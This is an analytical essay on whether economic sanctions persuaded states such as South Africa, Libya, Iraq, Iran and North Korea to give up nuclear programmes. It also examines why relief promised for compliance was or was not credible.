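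The sanctions also took a very long time to work. In 1998, after 12 years of broad American sanctions and six years of UN sanctions, Libya's nuclear programme was still growing, and anyone judging the case then would have called it a failure. Jentleson and Whytock conclude that studies of sanctions should allow for such delays. But states imposing sanctions can safely wait only if the target makes slow progress. If Libya's engineers had been as capable as Pakistan's, Qaddafi could have had a bomb before the Lockerbie trial began.

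## Did sanctions lead South Africa to dismantle its bombs?

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then destroyed them all. It had six bombs when President F. W. de Klerk decided in late 1989 to scrap them. It was under heavy sanctions at the time, but most aimed to end apartheid, the country's system of white minority rule and racial segregation. The governments imposing them did not know for certain that the bombs existed. Sanctions probably contributed by making de Klerk want to end the country's isolation, but the end of the war in Angola and the change of president explain the timing better.

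### Why South Africa built the bomb

South Africa mined a lot of uranium and began secret work on enriching it in the 1960s. In 1974 Prime Minister John Vorster approved the development of a nuclear explosive and a test site in the Kalahari Desert. De Klerk (1993) said in *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session* that South Africa decided in 1974 to build a deterrent. Stumpf (1995), a senior nuclear official who oversaw the dismantling, said the programme was officially for peaceful uses, such as mining, until about 1977.

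The threat de Klerk cited came from Angola, which won independence from Portugal in 1975. South African troops entered the civil war there that October with secret American backing, which Congress ended when it became public. Cuba sent troops with Soviet weapons to fight on the other side, and its force eventually reached 50,000. South Africa had no ally it could count on if the war spread to its own territory or to Namibia, which it then ruled.

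The government planned to use the bomb mainly to force the United States to help. Under a strategy approved in 1978, it would first leave others unsure whether it had the bomb. If Soviet-backed forces threatened its territory, it would privately tell Washington, and perhaps others, that it did. If that failed, it would announce the bomb publicly or test one underground. P. W. Botha, who led the country from 1978 to 1989, said, "Once we set this thing off, the Yanks will come running" (quoted in Pauly, *I at Least Want to Be Guilty*, the South Africa chapter of *The Art of Coercion*).

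A few bombs were enough for this plan, and the government aimed for seven. It finished its first device in 1979 and, in 1982, its first bomb that an aircraft could carry. Stumpf put the cost of the whole programme at about $200 million over ten years, though the African National Congress (ANC), the main movement against apartheid, suspected the true figure was higher.

### The nuclear cut-off of the 1970s

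The first sanctions did target the nuclear programme. In 1975 and 1976 the United States stopped supplying fuel for Safari-1, a research reactor it had provided, and kept South Africa's advance payment until 1981. A 1978 American law then banned nuclear exports to countries that did not accept inspections of all their nuclear plants. Under that law, the United States refused to release uranium it had already enriched for South Africa's Koeberg power station, but still billed the country for the enrichment.

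These penalties fell on the Safari-1 and Koeberg reactors, which were under IAEA safeguards, and not on the pilot enrichment plant that made the bomb material, which was closed to inspectors. The pilot plant also made replacement fuel for Safari-1, and a larger plant later supplied Koeberg. The larger plant shut in 1995 because its fuel was too expensive, so the cut-off cost South Africa money. But the cut-off also gave the government a civilian reason to keep enriching uranium.

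Stumpf argues that the fuel cut-off pushed South Africa towards a full weapons programme and lost the United States what little influence it had. He is probably right about the influence, but his claim about the weapons programme is weaker, because Vorster had approved the test site before the fuel stopped. Stumpf also worked for the corporation that the United States was penalising.

Threats did have an effect in 1977. That August, the Soviet Union told the United States that its satellites had spotted South Africa's nuclear test site in the Kalahari. President Jimmy Carter's ambassador warned that a test would have "the most serious consequences for all aspects of our relations", and France threatened to withhold fuel for the Koeberg nuclear power plant. South Africa abandoned the site and cancelled its test. But it had planned only a "cold" test, which would have used depleted uranium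 and caused no nuclear explosion, because its enrichment plant did not produce highly enriched uranium until January 1978. The government approved plans for weapons in April 1978.

Pauly thinks that the threats were credible but that South Africa's leaders expected punishment whatever they did. Andre Buys, a scientist in the weapons programme, later described their reasoning: "If I have to take the punishment, I at least want to be guilty."

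### The heavier sanctions over apartheid

In November 1977 the UN Security Council made an arms embargo on South Africa compulsory. Much heavier economic pressure came in the mid-1980s, as protests against apartheid spread inside the country and abroad. Foreign banks called in their loans in 1985, and the next year the US Congress passed the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act over President Ronald Reagan's veto. Pauly cites one estimate that financial sanctions cost between $15 billion and $27 billion. From 1975 to 1991 the economy grew by about 1.6 percent a year, while the population grew by 3 percent. Sanctions were only one reason for the slow economic growth.

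The 1986 act did contain a nuclear demand. It banned nuclear trade until South Africa joined the NPT, which would have meant giving up the bombs. But the five conditions for lifting the act's main sanctions all concerned apartheid:

- releasing political prisoners, including Nelson Mandela;
- ending the state of emergency;
- legalising banned political parties;
- repealing two of the main race laws;
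- starting negotiations on democratic government.

An American envoy told Foreign Minister Pik Botha in 1986 that joining the treaty would not bring relief from the broader sanctions without political reform. Under the compliance test, South Africa could therefore gain very little by giving up the bomb alone. Governments still pressed the nuclear demand separately. In August 1988, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union jointly urged South Africa to join the treaty, a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1988).

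The weapons programme went ahead as the economic pressure grew. In September 1985 a cabinet committee reviewed it and kept the target of seven bombs. The committee dropped plans to make plutonium but approved 36 million rand for better facilities, more than three times the programme's yearly budget in the early 1980s. Stumpf thinks the limit of seven may have been the first sign of a reversal. Pauly thinks the government was defying the pressure, which fits better because seven had been the target since 1979 and the budget kept rising.

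The threat of losing its IAEA membership led South Africa to offer talks on joining the NPT, but the country kept building weapons. The agency's Board voted 22 to 12 in 1987 to suspend South Africa's membership. That September, P. W. Botha announced that he was prepared to negotiate on joining the treaty, and the agency put off the decision on suspension.

### From dismantling to disclosure

P. W. Botha had a stroke in January 1989, and de Klerk succeeded him as president in September. De Klerk immediately asked senior officials and ministers to plan the end of the weapons programme, and approved their plan in November. Staff took the bombs apart, melted down the uranium and destroyed the designs, while a retired physics professor checked that nothing was missing.

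| Date | Nuclear programme | Apartheid and sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| November 1989 | De Klerk orders an end to the programme | Both still in place |
| February 1990 | Pilot enrichment plant closes | De Klerk legalises the ANC and frees Mandela |
| July 1990 | Work begins on dismantling the first bomb | American sanctions continue |
| June 1991 | Dismantling nearly complete | South Africa meets the last American conditions on apartheid |
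| 10 July 1991 | South Africa joins the NPT | President George H. W. Bush lifts the 1986 act's sanctions |
| 24 March 1993 | De Klerk reveals that the bombs existed | Talks on majority rule continue |
| April 1994 | IAEA still checking the dismantling | ANC wins the first democratic election |

South Africa had already met the apartheid conditions for sanctions relief in June 1991, and American officials did not yet have proof that it had built any bombs. Both facts are evidence against reading the events of 10 July 1991 as an exchange of sanctions relief for nuclear disarmament. South Africa did get a smaller reward for joining the treaty, the end of American nuclear sanctions.

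De Klerk could have joined the treaty sooner, since he had decided to give up the weapons 20 months earlier. *Robin E. Möser. Disarming Apartheid* (MacKinnon, 2025), a review of the historian's archival study, reports two reasons for the delay. De Klerk feared a backlash from white conservatives who already opposed his reforms, and his government wanted neighbouring states to join first so that it could present the treaty as a diplomatic win.

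South Africa did not admit at first that it had built nuclear weapons. The treaty did not require it to describe a programme that had ended before it joined, and officials feared that if they confessed, South Africa would be treated like Iraq, where inspectors were then dismantling a secret programme. South Africa declared its bomb-grade uranium, and IAEA inspectors did not ask what it had been for. De Klerk told parliament about the weapons in 1993, after the ANC and American officials had begun to suspect that his government was hiding bomb parts. The IAEA confirmed in August 1994 that South Africa had dismantled the weapons.

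### The end of the threat from Angola

In his speech, de Klerk attributed the decision to South Africa's improved security. In December 1988, South Africa, Cuba and Angola signed an agreement under which Cuban troops would leave Angola and Namibia would become independent. The Soviet Union was also cutting its support for Angola and the ANC. De Klerk said the bomb had become superfluous and "an obstacle to the development of South Africa's international relations".

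De Klerk's explanation has the best support. The threat he described was the government's original reason for wanting a deterrent, and it had largely gone by the time he took office. Stumpf also thinks the end of that threat made it possible for South Africa to give up its bombs. According to MacKinnon, Möser reached much the same conclusion from archives and interviews, including one with de Klerk.

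Better security does not fully explain the decision to dismantle the bombs. South Africa built another warhead as late as 1989, after the agreement on Angola. Some of the events de Klerk later cited also came too late to have caused the decision. He told ministers in September 1989 that he intended to dismantle the arsenal, two months before the Berlin Wall fell and more than two years before the Soviet Union broke up.

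A government that no longer needs a weapon does not have to destroy it. Liberman (2001), in *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb*, thought that the foreign threat was remote even when South Africa was building its arsenal, and that the bombs were of limited use against it. Babbage's *White Elephants* (2004) reports that Liberman also argued that keeping a few bombs would not have endangered the country and that scrapping them saved little money. The arsenal was cheap and secret, so de Klerk could have stored it.

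### A new president

The change of president helps to explain why South Africa acted in 1989. In *A Balanced Approach to the NPT* (1988), the South African Department of Foreign Affairs had already argued for signing the treaty, writing that the bomb had not deterred ANC attacks and had brought more foreign pressure. The state arms company Armscor and the Atomic Energy Corporation disagreed, and the department could not win the argument while P. W. Botha was president.

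De Klerk took the ministry's side. The FW de Klerk Foundation's *On the 30th anniversary of decision to dismantle nuclear programme* states that he had always had serious doubts about the weapons. If so, his doubts did not stop him from working on the programme. Van Wyk and Möser (2019), in *1989 in South(ern) Africa*, list him as a member of the cabinet committee that had overseen it since the late 1970s.

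De Klerk also faced less resistance than Botha would have a few years earlier. By 1989 Armscor saw a better future in satellites and conventional weapons, and the Atomic Energy Corporation wanted to join the treaty. De Klerk later recalled that nobody argued forcefully against him. Another president might therefore have made the same choice, although Botha did not, and he faced the same security situation for most of 1989.

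### Fear of a black-majority government with the bomb

Babbage prefers a third explanation, that de Klerk's government destroyed the bombs and joined the treaty to "tie the hands" of a future ANC government that might misuse the weapons or pass them to others.

A foreign ministry memo, *Main Points Arising from Luncheon on 14 November 1989* (Carter, 1989), records a discussion with the Atomic Energy Corporation about what would happen if the ANC came to power. Van Wyk and Möser read the memo as showing that the corporation wanted to join the treaty quickly because the ANC might come to power. Niel Barnard, the head of intelligence, later said that keeping the bombs from the ANC was "an important reason" for dismantling them. He worried about Mandela's friendship with Qaddafi.

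The evidence about de Klerk himself suggests that he did not dismantle the bombs to keep the ANC from inheriting them. Stumpf never had the impression that de Klerk feared the ANC would use the weapons irresponsibly. He thought de Klerk simply wanted to avoid complicating a difficult transfer of power. MacKinnon writes that Möser's book reports no support for the inheritance motive in archives or interviews. This is hard to reconcile with the memo and Barnard's remark in Möser's earlier article. De Klerk's silence about the motive is also weak evidence, because he had good reason not to admit to it while negotiating with Mandela.

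South Africa's highly enriched uranium is another difficulty for Babbage's argument. De Klerk's government kept it, and ANC-led governments have since held on to large amounts despite American efforts to get them to give it up. A government determined to keep bomb material from its successor would have sold or diluted it. But joining the treaty placed the uranium under inspection, which would bind the next government. Fear of an ANC bomb therefore probably influenced some officials, and it helps explain why they destroyed the weapons and designs instead of storing them.

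### How much credit do the sanctions deserve?

Liberman tested explanations based on security, the interests of government agencies and international pressure. He found some support for each but no evidence that could decide between them. The nuclear cut-off of the 1970s failed to prevent the bombs, since South Africa built all of them after the cut-off began. The sanctions over apartheid are more likely to have contributed to the dismantling.

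The best case that sanctions led South Africa to disarm starts with de Klerk's wish to end the country's isolation. According to Stumpf, de Klerk told ministers and officials in September 1989 that he would make South Africa a respected member of the world community again. He said this meant creating a fully democratic political system, dismantling the arsenal and joining the NPT. Without sanctions, South Africa would have been much less isolated, and its government might have quietly kept the bombs even though it no longer needed them, since they were cheap and secret. Alexander (2012), in *Assessing the Net Effects of Sanctions on the Proliferation of Weapons*, counts South Africa among the cases that show sanctions to be a useful tool against the spread of nuclear weapons.

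De Klerk's remarks at a cabinet retreat in December 1989 also seem to support this view. After a briefing on the damage from sanctions, he said the government could hold out for another ten or fifteen years, but asked whether ministers wanted the "sanctions, sabotage and terror" that would bring. But he had already approved the nuclear plan by then, and was arguing for negotiating an end to apartheid. That same month, American, British and Soviet officials could offer him little for joining the NPT while apartheid remained.

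The apartheid sanctions seem to have affected the bombs mostly through domestic politics. Along with unrest at home and the end of the Cold War, they helped persuade white leaders to give up minority rule. Once de Klerk had decided to seek a settlement with the ANC and return to normal foreign relations, the weapons were a liability. This makes South Africa a partial success for sanctions, but a poor example of nonproliferation sanctions working as intended. The sanctions that helped most were aimed at apartheid, and lifting them was mainly a reward for ending it.

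## Can a state trust that sanctions will end if it complies?

South Africa's leaders built their bombs partly because they believed other countries would punish them over apartheid whatever they did about the nuclear programme. Other governments have had similar doubts, often with good reason. Iraq gave up its banned weapons in the 1990s, but the sanctions stayed and the United States invaded in 2003. Libya did get relief, but eight years after its deal the United States helped to overthrow Qaddafi. Iran was keeping to the 2015 agreement when the United States left it. Broken promises don't rule out new deals, as Iran signed that agreement less than four years after Qaddafi's death, but they probably make a target state ask for more and give up less.

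### How a stronger threat can weaken a promise

In the compliance test, sanctions put pressure on a target only to the extent that complying would avoid them:

pressure to comply = (chance of sanctions after defiance − chance of sanctions after compliance) × cost of the sanctions.

A threat of sanctions can become more believable and still put less pressure on a state to comply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a target state would lose 100 units under sanctions. It sees a 60 percent chance of sanctions if it defies the sender and a 10 percent chance if it complies. Its expected loss is therefore 60 if it defies and 10 if it complies, and the pressure to comply is the difference, 50. The sender then grows much stronger, and the target becomes 90 percent sure that defiance would bring sanctions. But the target also suspects that such a strong sender would keep the sanctions on after it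 complied, to get something else, and it puts the chance of that at 50 percent. The pressure falls to 40.

*When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to Pauly's *The Art of Coercion*, describes an "assurance dilemma" in which whatever a state does to make its threat more believable makes its promise not to punish less believable. *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (Pauly, 2024) studies this dilemma through the nuclear talks with Iran.

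Pauly gives three reasons why a sender might continue punishing a state that has complied, and a remedy for each. Bargaining theorists have often assumed that a promise to stop is credible on its own. They reasoned that punishment also harms the sender, so it has no reason to continue once it gets what it wants.

- The sender usually has several complaints, and a target that satisfies one may still suffer for the others. The sender can attach a separate penalty to each demand.
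- Other governments, or hard-liners in the sender's own government, may punish the target anyway. The sender can keep them out of the talks.
- A confession may give the sender new evidence and invite further threats. The sender can show the target how much it already knows.

American and British negotiators did all of this with Libya. Pauly thinks something similar helped in 2015, when the United States limited the talks to Iran's nuclear programme and worked out which sanctions were tied to which dispute. But American governments seldom emphasise assurances. In the National Security Strategies the White House has published since 1987, Pauly counted on average thirteen times as many threats as assurances.

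A frightening enough threat can win some concessions even without a promise that compliance will end it. Pauly accepts that Iran scaled back its weapons work in 2003 because it feared an American attack, although nobody had tried to reassure it. But Iran gave up only part of the programme and hid some of the rest.

The problem is worse for sanctions already in force than for threatened ones. A sender that has only threatened sanctions can keep its promise by doing nothing. It has to act to end existing sanctions, and a hostile legislature, a lobby or a Security Council veto can stop it.

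### An experiment on power and restraint

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that a powerful state can offset the doubts its strength creates by earning a reputation for restraint. It earns that reputation by keeping its agreements and not making new demands later.

They tested the idea in March 2018 on 1,028 Americans, who read about an imaginary crisis set in 2025 and answered as if they were policy advisers. In the story, China demands that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China threatens to harass American forces in the area if the United States refuses, and promises peaceful relations if it agrees.

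The researchers randomly varied two facts. Some people read that China had the stronger forces in the region, and others read that the United States did. Some read that China had kept a 2020 deal with Vietnam over different islands, and others read that it had later demanded more from Vietnam. The table shows how much each fact changed the average answer, on five-point scales for the first two rows and a four-point scale for the last.

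| | China is stronger | China kept its deal with Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that China would carry out its threat | +0.40 | No clear effect |
| Belief that China would keep its promise | −0.18 | +0.34 |
| Willingness to resist the demand | −0.18 | −0.29 |

Power made the threat more believable and the promise less so, as the theory predicts. On balance it still helped China, because it strengthened the threat about twice as much as it weakened the promise. But respondents started out unsure whether China would act at all, so there was plenty of room for the threat to become more believable. Cebul and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that extra power could backfire when the target already takes the threat seriously. The American position towards Iraq or North Korea is closer to that case. The reputation for restraint made people about 13 percent less willing to resist, without weakening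 the threat.

The effects were modest, with power and reputation each explaining less than 2 percent of the variation in how firmly people wanted to resist. The respondents were ordinary citizens thinking about someone else's islands, whereas a government deciding whether to disarm may be thinking about its own survival. The experiment is decent evidence that people reason this way, but little evidence of how much the reasoning matters in a real nuclear dispute.

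### Iraq disarmed and the sanctions stayed

Iraq was rushing to build a nuclear bomb when it lost the Gulf War in early 1991. That April, in Resolution 687, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and kept the near-total trade ban it had imposed when Iraq invaded Kuwait. Under paragraph 22, which Iraq's ambassador later quoted in the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 27 March 1997 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (1997), the part of the ban that stopped other countries from buying Iraqi goods, mostly oil, would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed.

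Within seven weeks, President George H. W. Bush said he did not want to lift the sanctions "as long as Saddam Hussein is in power". His remark is in *Myth*, a dated list of American statements by the Institute for Public Accuracy, an advocacy group. Bush's secretary of state, James Baker, said much the same. Fletcher and Theodoulou (1991), in *Baker Says Sanctions Must Stay as Long*, pointed out that this position went beyond the terms of the ceasefire.

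*Sanctions with Inspectors*, the Iraq chapter of Pauly's *The Art of Coercion*, uses Saddam Hussein's recordings of many meetings with his advisers, which American forces captured in 2003. Saddam first ordered his scientists to restart the nuclear work, then changed his mind and had Iraq's banned weapons destroyed. But he did this in secret and had many of the records destroyed too, so Iraq could not later prove that the weapons were gone. By August 1991 he was complaining that he had given up everything and that the Americans had given him nothing in return, "not even a piece of bread". He was still hiding a good deal from inspectors, including a biological weapons programme.

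For the next four years Iraq admitted roughly what it thought the inspectors already knew. In November 1993 it accepted long-term monitoring, which it had refused for two years, and hoped that the sanctions would end at once, but they did not. France and Russia wanted to ease them step by step as Iraq complied, but the United States and Britain insisted on complete disarmament first. In 1994 Saddam moved troops towards Kuwait to try to frighten the Council into lifting the sanctions, then backed down.

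In August 1995 Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan and began talking to inspectors. Iraq rushed to admit whatever he might reveal. Officials locked boxes of weapons documents in a henhouse on Kamil's chicken farm and hinted that inspectors should look there. The CIA concluded in 2004 that Iraq had really been trying to come clean and that major concealment ended in 1995. Iraq had feared that a confession would bring more punishment, and at the time this one did. Inspectors learned about biological weapons they had not suspected, and Western governments decided that Iraq was very good at hiding things.

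In *Policy Speech on Iraq*, Albright (1997) then rejected the idea that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. She said Iraq also had to comply with every other Council resolution, including those on missing Kuwaitis and the repression of its own people. She called the evidence "overwhelming" that Saddam's intentions would never be peaceful, and said a change of government could lead to a change in American policy. Iraq's ambassador protested the next day that this contradicted paragraph 22. He had a point about oil exports, because the paragraph made their return depend only on disarmament. But elsewhere in the resolution, the Council had said it would consider Iraq's wider conduct when it reviewed the ban on sales to Iraq.

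American officials did not keep to one position on whether compliance would end the sanctions on Iraq. In November 1997, during a dispute over inspectors, President Clinton said Saddam Hussein had ensured that sanctions would last "until the end of time or as long as he lasts". The same day, his national security adviser, Sandy Berger, said compliance was necessary for relief but perhaps not sufficient. In February 1998, the administration said it would block any easing even if Iraq kept a new agreement on inspections, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Albright Says Iraq Deal Satisfies Main U.S. Goals*. Nine months later, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said that few sanctions had ever come with a clearer road map.

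Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". In August 1998 he stopped cooperating with the inspectors. Two months later Congress made his removal official American policy, and in December the United States and Britain bombed Iraq.

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, when an American invasion looked likely. Pauly concedes that the assurance dilemma does not explain this, since Iraq gave way without any promise it could believe. Iraq gained nothing by giving way. In March 2003 President George W. Bush gave Saddam 48 hours to leave the country, but he had said in private that American troops would go in even if Saddam left.

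The recordings are unusually good evidence because Saddam was talking to his own ministers and had no foreign audience to persuade. They support the view that he stopped cooperating because he saw no way to get the sanctions lifted. The United States also had reason to distrust Iraq, which had lied about its biological weapons for four years. And some officials valued the sanctions for keeping Iraq weak. Brent Scowcroft, who had been the first President Bush's national security adviser, later said they had worked because Saddam never rebuilt his conventional army. A state can hardly use sanctions both to keep a government weak and to bargain with it, because a government that expects to stay under sanctions has nothing to gain by bargaining.

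### What happened to Libya

Libya fared much better at first. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in April 2004, four months after Qaddafi agreed to disarm. It restored full diplomatic relations in May 2006 and took Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism that June. In 2007 Libya won a seat on the Security Council. The United States never gave Qaddafi a written security guarantee, but Britain and Libya signed a joint letter in 2006 promising not to use force against each other, as *They Will Laugh at Us* reports.

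Qaddafi still complained that he had received too little in return for his weapons. In November 2009 Libya refused at the last moment to let its final 5.2 kilograms of highly enriched uranium leave for Russia. According to leaked American cables, Qaddafi's son Saif al-Islam told the American ambassador that Libya was fed up with how slowly relations were improving. The uranium left about a month later. The family was then complaining about the size of the reward, not about its own safety.

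An uprising began in February 2011. As Qaddafi's troops closed in on the rebel city of Benghazi, the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, and the United States, Britain, France and their allies began bombing. Rebels caught and killed Qaddafi in October.

Pauly considers this a broken promise by both governments. A defender of the intervention could reply that the 2003 bargain was about weapons and terrorism and gave Qaddafi no licence to kill his own people. That is reasonable, but it would not reassure another ruler who was thinking of disarming and had enemies at home.

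The bargain hardly came up when President Obama and his advisers debated the intervention. Obama recalled that a few younger staff members worried that countries like Iran might decide they needed nuclear weapons as protection, but the discussion moved on. Nobody seems to have decided to break the promise. They were thinking about Benghazi, and most of them had not made the promise themselves.

It is less clear that disarming led to Qaddafi's death. His nuclear programme barely worked in 2003, and even if he had kept it, he might not have had a bomb by 2011.

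### What North Korea said about Libya

Days after the bombing of Libya began, North Korea's foreign ministry said that the 2003 deal had been a trick to disarm the country before attacking it. After the nuclear test of January 2016, North Korean state media named Saddam and Qaddafi as rulers who had fallen after giving up their nuclear programmes. In spring 2018, while the United States and North Korea were preparing for the Singapore summit, John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, proposed Libya as the model for North Korea. Senior North Korean diplomats angrily rejected the comparison. One said that Libya had merely installed a few pieces of equipment, whereas North Korea already had the bomb.

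Qaddafi's fall in 2011 cannot explain why North Korea built nuclear weapons, because North Korea had already tested two devices by then. It kept bargaining after his death, agreeing four months later to pause nuclear tests and enrichment at Yongbyon in return for American food aid, though the deal collapsed within weeks over a rocket launch. North Korea also benefits from citing Libya, because doing so makes its refusal to disarm look like America's fault.

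Some evidence suggests that the North Korean leadership is sincere. In March 2013 Kim Jong Un warned his party's Central Committee about countries in the Middle East that had yielded to pressure, given up their deterrent and then been attacked. He was speaking to his own officials, which makes it somewhat more likely that he meant what he said, but the state published the speech, so he knew that foreigners would read it. Outsiders have no recordings of his private meetings, as they do of Saddam Hussein's in Iraq.

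Libya's example most likely hardened a decision that North Korea's leaders had already made. It gave them a strong reason to refuse Bolton's plan for them to hand over everything first and trust the United States afterwards, but they still offered to trade away part of the programme in Hanoi in 2019. Pauly argues in *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* that American military signals in Korea should aim to deter an attack, not to force disarmament, because pursuing disarmament can undermine deterrence.

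### Do governments judge a sender by how it treats others?

Perhaps none of this history has much effect on whether states trust later promises to lift sanctions. The political scientist Jonathan Mercer argued in 1996 that governments tend to attribute another state's good behaviour to circumstances, so it earns that state little lasting credit. Cebul and colleagues disagree with him but accept that reputations fade with time.

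Iran is the best case for the sceptics. In March 2011 its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, publicly mocked Qaddafi for packing up his nuclear equipment and handing it to the West, but four years later Khamenei accepted a nuclear deal with the same countries. Saddam also seems to have cared more about his own dealings with the United States than about its record elsewhere. At a meeting in 1998, one of his vice presidents said that the United States was losing its reputation after Somalia and would not invade. Saddam agreed that a full war was unlikely, but he said that Iraq's own experience pointed to the worst and told his advisers to prepare for it. The United States and Britain bombed Iraq that December.

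Some evidence points the other way. Qaddafi nearly backed out of his deal when American troops captured Saddam. In the experiment, China's treatment of Vietnam changed what Americans expected for themselves. But those respondents had just read about Vietnam in a short text with few other facts, and a real government has far more information.

On this evidence, a sender's treatment of a target affects that target's trust much more than anyone else's. After the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran's negotiators spent much of 2021 and 2022 asking for a guarantee that no later president would leave again. The Biden administration said it could not give one.

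### Can a sender make relief last?

When the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran learned that complying did not protect it. Its protection came from the enrichment equipment it had kept, which let it respond to the sanctions by enriching more uranium. Libya had shipped its equipment abroad and could not respond this way. A government that knows both cases has good reason to accept only a cap it can reverse.

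A year after the exit, Miller addressed the problem in *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), a short essay for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He made three proposals, which can be roughly tested against events since then.

One proposal was to involve Congress more closely, perhaps by letting it vote to disapprove a deal, so that both parties would feel bound by the result. Such a vote can show that both parties support a deal, but it doesn't create that support. Congress already had the power to disapprove the Iran deal in 2015. Every Republican senator opposed the deal, Democrats blocked the vote that would have rejected it, and the next Republican president withdrew from it.

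Miller also wanted relief to be prompt and meaningful, with government export credits and clear legal advice for companies. In 2019, European governments tried something similar on their own, setting up a payment company to keep some trade with Iran going despite the American sanctions. It completed one transaction and closed in 2023. This was not a fair test of Miller's idea, because he wanted the United States to back the trade, but it does suggest that nobody else can supply the relief. The memorandum of June 2026 is a better test of speed. Prompt relief is worth more to a target than slow relief, but it can be withdrawn just as quickly. The United States let Iran sell oil at once, then withdrew the permission within three weeks.

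His remaining proposal was to put nonproliferation ahead of other disputes, even if that sometimes meant lifting sanctions imposed for other reasons. Recent events support this proposal more than his others, but they also show how hard it is to follow. In September 2023 the United States let $6 billion of Iran's frozen oil money move to Qatar, for food and medicine, as part of a prisoner exchange. Hamas attacked Israel the next month, and the United States and Qatar agreed to keep Iran from using the money for the time being. Iran had already released its prisoners. Attacks on shipping likewise ended the 2026 memorandum. Iran's leaders know that few American presidents could ignore such events to protect a nuclear bargain.

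## Which conditions separated states that gave up from those that held out?

Two conditions each come close to separating the states that gave up their nuclear programmes from those that held out. The states that gave up generally depended on the sanctioning state for something they badly needed, and they could believe that complying would secure it. South Africa is the main exception, since it scrapped its bombs after it had stopped needing them.

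Iran has two rows in the table because it accepted a cap in 2015 and later broke it under very different conditions. The other entries describe the period when outside pressure mattered most, and several are judgement calls.

| State | Security threat | Stage of programme | Dependence on the sender | Coalition | Demand | Credibility of relief | Years under sanctions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
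| South Korea, 1975–76 | High | Planning | Very high: protection, reactor fuel | US and Canada | Stop early | High: sender need only hold back | 0 | Stopped |
| Taiwan, 1976–88 | High | Small-scale research | Very high: protection, reactor fuel | Mostly US | Stop early | High: sender need only hold back | 0 | Stopped, twice |
| Libya, 1986–2003 | Moderate, mainly from the US | Parts, no working plant | Moderate: oil equipment | UN until 1999, then US | Give up everything | High by 2003 | 17 | Gave up |
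| South Africa, 1977–89 | High until 1988, then low | Six bombs | Moderate: loans, trade | Broad | End apartheid; join the NPT | Low for the bombs alone | 12 | Dismantled |
| Iran, 2006–15 | High | Enriching, no bomb | High on oil buyers and banks | Broad from 2012 | Stop enriching, later a cap | Moderate | 8 | Capped |
| Iran, 2018–26 | High, then attacked | Enriching much more, no bomb | Lower: China buys the oil | Mostly US | End enrichment, and more | Low | 8 | Broke the cap |
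| Pakistan, 1979–2001 | High | Plant under construction, later a bomb | High: aid, IMF loans | US, wider in 1998 | Stop, later a cap | Low: relief came without compliance | 13, with a gap | Kept its bombs |
| India, 1998–2001 | Moderate | Tested weapons | Low | Partial | Cap | Low: relief came without compliance | 3 | Kept its bombs |
| North Korea, 2006–26 | High | Tested weapons | Very high on China, none on the US | Universal on paper | Give up everything | Low | 20 | Enlarged its arsenal |

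### Testing the conditions one at a time

Serious threats did not keep states from giving up their weapons programs. South Korea and Taiwan both faced enemies that claimed their whole territory, yet they stopped before anyone had imposed a sanction. South Korea is the stronger counterexample to the idea that threatened states hold out, because the United States had just withdrawn troops that protected it. The level of threat better explains changes within one country than differences between countries. South Africa, for example, decided to scrap its bombs less than a year after the agreement on Angola.

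Programmes were easier to stop early. The clearest exception is South Africa, which gave up six finished bombs, but Pakistan doesn't fit either, since it had no bomb in 1979 and carried on. Not yet having a bomb doesn't make a state likely to give up, but it does make a bargain possible. The Carnegie Endowment described in 2018 how a state under pressure can turn an unfinished programme from a liability into leverage by offering to forswear weapons in exchange for relief. Iran did roughly this in 2015.

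States' dependence on the country sanctioning them better separates those that gave up from those that held out. Pakistan is the exception, since it tested its weapons while waiting for IMF money that the United States could help to block. North Korea fits the pattern because it depended on China, which seldom wanted to press as hard as the United States did.

The size of the coalition is a poor guide to whether a state gave up its nuclear programme. North Korea held out even though every member of the Security Council voted for all 11 resolutions against it, while the United States got South Korea and Taiwan to give up almost alone. Libya is the strongest counterexample, since it kept its programmes while under UN sanctions and gave them up four years after the Council had suspended those sanctions. A broad coalition matters most when no single government controls what the target needs.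 The United States bought almost nothing from Iran, so it needed Europe and Asia to stop buying Iranian oil.

Smaller demands should be easier to accept, and Iran's acceptance of a cap on its nuclear program is good evidence that they are. India fits this pattern least well, because Washington asked it only for a cap in 1998 and it did little beyond the testing halt it had already announced. Libya handed over its entire nuclear program, but little of the equipment worked.

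Credible relief fits eight of the nine rows, more than any other condition. South Africa is the exception, because nobody had offered to lift the main sanctions in return for giving up its bombs. Some of this fit may be hindsight, since a promise is easier to call credible once the target has accepted it. For Libya and Iran, there is evidence of credibility besides their acceptance. Libya had seen the UN sanctions end after it settled the Lockerbie case, and Iran had received more than a year of interim relief before it signed the final deal.

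The length of sanctions does not separate the states that gave up from those that held out. Libya gave up after 17 years, or 25 counting from 1978, as Alexander does. Iran spent about eight years under sanctions in each of its rows, with opposite results. North Korea least fits the idea that long sanctions wear a target down.

### Economic pain

How much a state lost to sanctions did not decide whether it gave up. North Korea lost far more than India, and both kept their weapons. South Korea and Taiwan had lost nothing when they stopped their weapons programs. Iran accepted a cap on its nuclear program under heavy sanctions, then broke it under similarly heavy ones.

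Libya fits least well with the idea that economic hardship makes states give up their nuclear programs, since it sped up its nuclear work in the 1990s, when its oil income was low, and disarmed after that income had recovered.

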